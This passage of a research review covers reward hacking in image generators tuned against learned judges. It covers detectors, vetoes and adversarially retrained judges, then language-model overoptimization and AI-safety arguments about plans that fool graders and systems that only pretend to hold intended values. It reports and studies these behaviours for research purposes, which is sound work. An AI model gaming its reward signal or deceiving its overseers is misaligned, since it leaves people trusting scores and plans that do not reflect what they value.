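Each reward mostly improved the measures most closely related to it. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that often got the objects or their positions wrong. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes built around the named objects, with lower aesthetic scores. All four settings also produced structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

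To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing an artifact, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. With ties counted as half correct, HPS was right for 53 percent of the pairs, hardly better than guessing, and the aesthetic score was right for only 42 percent. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs.

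These results help explain why the combination helped only partly. It produced steadier and more balanced gains, because each reward model limits exploits that lower its own score. But adding reward models does little against an error that none of them penalizes. On the 143 tied pairs, summing the two scores would rank the images by HPS alone.

Hong and colleagues therefore added ArtifactReward, which scores an image by the probability that an existing vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined the question's wording automatically, using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward chose correctly in 80 percent of the pairs.

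The table shows how GPT-4o rated images from the larger version of Janus-Pro on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

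Training on HPS alone made the images prettier but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. ArtifactReward made them considerably more realistic but somewhat less attractive. But on the smaller version of Janus-Pro, all four original settings improved all three ratings, even without ArtifactReward. Either the training helped that model overall despite the artifacts, or GPT-4o failed to detect many of them.

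### Detectors that can only take reward away

ArtifactReward is another frozen judge that a search can exploit, and it was wrong on 39 of the 202 pairs. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, use detectors in a way that rewards the generator less for exploiting them. They work partly at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people compare images without knowing which model made them.

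The generator FLUX.2-dev was first tuned on PickScore alone, and separately on a new reward model trained on about five million Arena votes. In both cases the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell, so training a reward model on that many votes did not remove the problem. Some reward models led the generator to add unrequested garbled text, much as optimizing images against CLIP produces written words. The tuned generator also drifted toward photorealism when prompted for a cartoon.

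Their remedy is a veto. If $z$ is an image's normalized preference reward, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a known fault and 0 otherwise, the generator receives

$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

If a detector flags an image, a reward of 1.5 drops to 0, while a reward of −0.5 stays the same. Passing the check doesn't raise an image's reward. As with negative text targets for CLIP, someone has to notice a fault before they can penalize it.

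The full method also rewards images for including what the prompt asks for and averages the weights of separately tuned generators. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points on the leaderboard, which on a standard Elo scale means winning about 60 percent of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, rose only from 1,204 to 1,224, and the new score has a margin of error of 13 points. These gains come from human votes, but the reward model was trained on earlier votes from the same site, so it may fit the tastes of that site's users particularly well.

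### A ceiling for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, propose a different cause. They argue that each prompt has its own ceiling, the highest reward that any acceptable image for it can get. Common methods ignore this and minimize

$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

with one constant $C$ for all prompts. When $C$ lies above a prompt's ceiling, they say, training pushes the images past the ceiling and into reward hacking.

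The highest achievable reward probably differs between prompts. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found clearly different ranges of reward. Training the reward model on pairs of images would allow these differences even if the prompts were equally easy, because adding the same amount to the reward of every image for one prompt doesn't change the training error.

The constant $C$ cannot be the cause, however, because it has no effect on the gradient, so setting it to 1 or to 1,000 gives the same updates. The argument is still useful because it shows that nothing in this loss makes the search stop at the ceiling. Images above the ceiling are bad by definition, so the proof does not show how easily a search can find them.

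The paper's own method first generates 50 images per prompt. It keeps an image only if no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one, then trains the generator toward the scores of the kept images. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks for signs of damage and can remove a reward model. It removed HPS after 200 steps and CLIP after 600, leaving ICT and HP, two reward models from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Training then continued with only those two and without the precomputed target scores.

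The full method beat the original generator on all four rewards at once for 17.1 percent of prompts, compared with 12.4 to 13.4 percent for weighted sums with a single constant. Two simpler versions that used only the prompt-specific ceilings reached 10.8 and 13.7 percent. The ceilings alone made little difference, so most of the gain must come from other parts of the method. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the full method to the original generator 76 percent of the time and to tuning on HP alone 61 percent of the time.

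### Legible faults and a narrower style

Reward hacking through a generator tends to produce pictures with faults that people can describe, unlike gradient ascent on pixels. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against two reward models trained on the same mix of human preferences. One, HPSv3, is built on a vision-language model, and the other on the image generator itself.

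Both runs used a KL penalty but still ended in reward hacking. Faces and objects became rigid and turned toward the viewer, invented details accumulated, and the images converged on a few favoured styles. HPSv3 also led to excessive saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours and faces that did not belong in the scene. A reward model's architecture and earlier training can therefore affect how the images go wrong, even when the preference data are the same. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimized for HPSv3 that looks attractive and scores highly but violates details of its prompt.

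Without the KL term, a generator's images lose variety because the average reward doesn't include variety and is highest when the generator draws its top-scoring image for a prompt every time. Strong classifier guidance narrows the output for a similar reason.

Some fine patterns remain. Ba and colleagues associate CLIP with pixelated textures and HPS with oversaturation and vertical stripes, and report that each reward model produces similar artifacts under different training methods. But an artifact's appearance can be a misleading guide to which reward model caused it. For one prompt, experts attributed damage that began at step 200 to HPS, yet the average HPS score for that prompt fell from 0.256 to 0.224 between steps 100 and 500. The ICT score rose from 0.784 to 0.866 over the same period, so ICT better fits the definition of a hacked reward.

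### When another model checks the result

Most of these studies measure damage with reward models not used in training, or with general models such as GPT-4o. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the DiT-Reward score kept rising after the ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash had peaked. Such checks are better than relying on the optimized score, but the checking models are also learned, and many share CLIP features or similar preference data with the reward model used in training.

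A drop in a held-out score is more informative than a steady score, because reward models can miss artifacts. On Hong and colleagues' artifact pairs, HPS was almost at chance and ImageReward was right only 68 percent of the time. The high held-out scores Hwang and colleagues obtained with their regularizer therefore cannot show that the images were free of artifacts, and no people rated those images. Human ratings can also vary with the question and the raters, but they measure preference directly instead of predicting it.

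### Updating the judge during training

If the judge stays fixed, the generator can keep using any exploit it finds. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, instead retrain the judge as the generator improves. Their method, Adv-GRPO, works as follows with PickScore as the reward:

1. Another generator, Qwen-Image, makes eight reference images for each prompt.
2. Stable Diffusion 3 generates a group of images, and GRPO updates its weights to raise their PickScore.
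3. If the generated images score higher on average than the reference images, the program retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to tell the two sets apart.
4. Training continues with the updated judge.

The reference images provide the correction that a frozen judge lacks. If oversaturation raises the reward but is rare in the references, the next update can lower the score for it. An ideal judge trained only to separate equal numbers of the two kinds of image would have log-odds of

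$$\log p_{\text{reference}}(x) - \log p_{\text{generated}}(x)$$

Its score would therefore include a version of the missing $\log p(x)$, learned from the references. CLIP-JEM also trains its judge on images optimized against that judge, but the judge's weights are fixed before anyone uses it to make pictures.

Mao and colleagues compared Adv-GRPO with Flow-GRPO, which keeps the reward model frozen. The two methods reached almost the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, up from 21.70 for the original generator. Expert raters nevertheless preferred the Adv-GRPO images for quality in 70 percent of comparisons. With a KL penalty added, Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of only 21.84, and Mao and colleagues report that its images were also worse.

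Each comparison used 100 prompts. The paper implies 1,200 judgments per comparison in one place and 300 in another, but a 70 percent win rate would be well above chance with either number.

Mao and colleagues combined the score from a text-reading program, which checks whether requested words are readable, with the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference image. Raters preferred the new method's aesthetics in 85.3 percent of comparisons. The text-reading program stayed fixed, so this result is not evidence that updating the judge helps.

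Some of the original biases remained. Compared with untuned Stable Diffusion 3, the PickScore version won on aesthetics in 72.6 percent of comparisons but lost some image quality. The text-reading version followed prompts better but looked slightly less attractive. Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with DINO, a frozen vision model, and added a small trainable classifier to it. The resulting generator beat untuned Stable Diffusion 3 on prompt alignment, quality and aesthetics, where it won 72.4 percent of comparisons.

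A judge trained this way measures resemblance to the reference images, so its scores depend on which images people choose. In the main experiments, the references came from another generator, so the judge would learn not to penalize that generator's faults. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, Stable Diffusion 3 learned to generate images in an anime style.

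## What the image results are taken to show about AI judges of plans and values

An AI system that makes plans could use a learned judge to score them, much as image optimization uses a classifier to score images. Some writers on AI safety expect such a system to find plans that fool the judge, as some optimized images fool classifiers, while others take realistic generated pictures as a reason for optimism. Both sides argue by analogy, because none of the image experiments involved a judge of plans or values. The closest measurements come from language models that researchers optimized against reward models.

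### Selecting for the judge's errors

The pessimistic view rests on an argument that applies to any imperfect score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, named it Goodhart's curse. It combines Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target) with the optimizer's curse (the option with the highest estimated value is probably overestimated). Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* applies this to an AI system that has learned a function $U$ meant to match human values $V$. A powerful search for high $U$ will tend to end where $U$ is far above $V$, even though nothing in the system is searching for errors.

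One of its examples has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Each estimate is right on average, but choosing the action with the highest estimate selects a bad one about 90 percent of the time. The highest estimate among the five bad actions averages about $96.

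Arbital adds that gradient ascent on an imperfect estimate follows and amplifies errors that make the estimate too high. Fooling images fit this description, with the class score as the estimate $U$ and what people see as $V$. A reader's comment on the page links this problem to adversarial examples and suggests that the danger arises when a network estimates high-level features from an input with many adjustable values.

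The curse doesn't always lead to a bad choice, and according to Arbital, nobody has convincingly worked out when it does. In a counterexample from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, $U$ and $V$ are jointly normal and positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, an option with $U$ six standard deviations above average has an expected $V$ three standard deviations above average. The estimate is inflated, but choosing the highest $U$ is still the best strategy. Fooling images are a worse case, because the highest-scoring image may not show the object at all.

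Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment and a cautionary tale. Researchers have failed for over a decade to make networks perceive correctly across an exponentially large space of images. They argue that making AI systems follow human intentions across all possible images and texts may be even harder. The comparison is most worrying if a safe system must behave well on every input, including those a search would find.

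### Generated faces and the most face-like image

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws a more hopeful lesson from images. She responds to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, so that an AI system given a description of human values that left out boredom might prefer a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators rarely leave out the nose. She shows eight unselected portraits from a website of generated faces and says that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen.

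Grace compares a person who leaves out boredom when writing down values from memory to a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory. She argues that a network that learns from many examples would make smaller errors. These may be acceptable, because people's values also differ, and even one person might reach different values after reflection. She allows, as an important exception, that training could produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, while its real values could be arbitrarily far from them.

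In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the original argument avoids them. Critics of the faces example reply more specifically that a generator produces a typical face, whereas an AI system pursuing a goal would search for whatever scores highest. They say the proper comparison is therefore the image that a face detector scores as most face-like, and they doubt that it would look human.

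Bladon and Bent came close to running this test with their model of the brain's face area, and their images did contain parts of faces. But they constrained the search, and the results of unconstrained searches against ordinary classifiers usually support the critics.

Defenders of the example say it concerns what a network can learn, not whether a face detector can withstand attack. They also point out that setting a face generator's latent code to its most probable value gives an ordinary face. Critics reply that this maximizes probability, whereas someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable judge of excellence. They add that the most probable essay under a language model might be one word repeated to the end. Others object that an AI system could know exactly what people value and still not act on it.

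Generated faces are good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept without leaving out an essential part. They are little evidence about how a judge scores images that a search has selected, because the generator never had to maximize a judge's score. How much either result matters for a planning system depends on how that system chooses its plans.

### Systems that do not search for high grades

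Some alignment researchers think the mistake is to build a system that searches for whatever a judge rates highest. They object to designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the actor is built only to get high grades, a plan that fools the grader works as well as a good plan. They expect this problem even with simple goals, such as making diamonds or moving a single strawberry, so they don't think it comes from the complexity of human values.

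They compare two schoolchildren, one who wants to work hard and one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. The two behave alike at first, but as the second child becomes cleverer, he has a reason to look for ways to manipulate her judgment. The first child doesn't, because a plan that only looks like hard work doesn't appeal to him.

In the image setting, this is the difference between training a generator to draw dogs and searching for the image that a dog classifier scores highest. Grace describes a related possibility, in which a system tidies a house through a huge number of fixed reactions to particular situations. We wouldn't expect such a system to discover strange new routes to a tidy house, because it doesn't search for routes.

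This objection concerns how the finished system makes decisions, and its supporters accept that developers may use a grader during training. But training also searches for outputs that the grader scores highly. Image generators tuned against a reward model don't consult it when they draw pictures, yet they learned to produce artifacts that it scored too highly. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model that directly supplies its training signal than one that does something largely independent, such as inspecting the main system for hidden optimization. Removing the grader after training stops the search for new exploits, but the system may keep those it has already learned.

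### Overoptimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a language model's responses can be optimized against a learned judge before they get worse. Because human ratings were expensive, they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score defined the true quality, or gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

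They optimized the responses against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. In both cases, they measured the distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

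The gold reward $R$, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With both methods, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Under the first formula, the best-of-$n$ gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it on new data up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still fitted well.

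Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

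The decline matters for the analogy because the simplest form of the optimizer's curse cannot produce it. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent Gaussian noise $Z$. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold reward. This fraction can be small but never negative, as in Garrabrant's counterexample. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy could keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

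The gold judge was a neural network from the same family as the proxies, so the curves measure disagreement between networks. People might disagree with the proxy sooner or in other ways. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### How much optimization the data can support

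*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall when a language model learned directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. It also cites several papers that reduced the damage by combining reward models or making their scores more pessimistic. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This fits Arbital's warning that a search will exploit places where a system underestimates its own uncertainty.

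Aouad and colleagues studied how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship that the 2022 experiments had left unclear. Their theory treats each response as having an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a KL budget of $K$ and a probability $p$ that any given response is relevant to a prompt, the average gain is at most

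$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit. Supporting one more unit of KL takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

They tested how the results depend on the amount of data, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. They had 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts and found the value of $n$ that gave the highest average gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 percent. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40 percent.

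The slow growth is more certain than its exact formula. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent of the variation for that proxy, and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was more clearly the better fit. The gold judge was again a network, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing responses without retraining the language model.

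The proof also shows that the decline would be prevented by an ideal proxy, one that gives each response its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. When a system chooses by this proxy, its average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so stronger optimization does no harm on average. The falling curves must therefore come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal. Arbital makes a similar point about Bayesian corrections for the optimizer's curse, which work only if the assumed prior and variances are right.

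### Gradients, discrete text and distance

Most image searches use the judge's gradient, which a planning system might not have. Without it, exploitation is slower but still possible. Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images without gradients, and best-of-$n$ sampling needs only scores. But gradients allow far more optimization. Random sampling would need more than $10^{32}$ images to match the earlier linear scorer's gain of 12 standard deviations, while the largest language experiment used 60,000 responses.

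Text and actions also cannot be adjusted as finely as pixels. Replacing a word is a visible change, so text has no direct equivalent of 150,528 imperceptible changes adding up. There are still about $10^{470}$ possible sequences of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the language experiments show that discrete text can be overoptimized. The responses in those experiments came from a trained language model, which acts as a prior, so the experiments resemble tuning an image generator more than searching over pixels without constraints. The overlong answers are also a fault that people can read and describe.

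A third difference is how far the search moves from the judge's training data. Image searches can go far beyond the changes used in adversarial training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the original model could have written every response, yet the gold reward still fell. An AI system used to find new plans might have to go further, because plans close to familiar ones would add little. But these distances are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect, so KL can't be used to rank even these two methods by how strongly they optimize. A search can also fool a judge without moving far, since adversarial examples lie very close to real photographs.

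### Sampling against maximizing

Best-of-$n$ covers much of the range between sampling and maximizing. With $n = 1$, the system just samples, as the face generator does. As $n$ grows, it approaches a search for the highest-scoring response the model can produce.

Suppose one response in a million fools the judge into giving it a higher score than any honest response. The best of 100 responses will be such an exploit about 0.01 percent of the time. For the best of 60,000, the chance is about 6 percent, and for the best of ten million it is almost 100 percent. The judge and the language model are the same in all three cases, so whether a judge is safe depends on how strongly the system optimizes against it.

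This suggests stopping well before the maximum. Arbital lists such "mild optimization" as a possible remedy, along with conservative strategies that stay close to examples people have already approved. It warns that a search could also exploit a flaw in the definition of "mild" or "conservative". Some researchers worry that a system that stops early would lose to a competitor's system that maximizes. Opponents of grader-based designs reply that maximizing wastes effort, because the system must keep its own search from exploiting its judge.

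Choosing where to stop is also difficult. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they could compute the gold reward for any response. For a plan, the equivalent would be a reliable assessment of its results, which may not be available until someone has carried it out.
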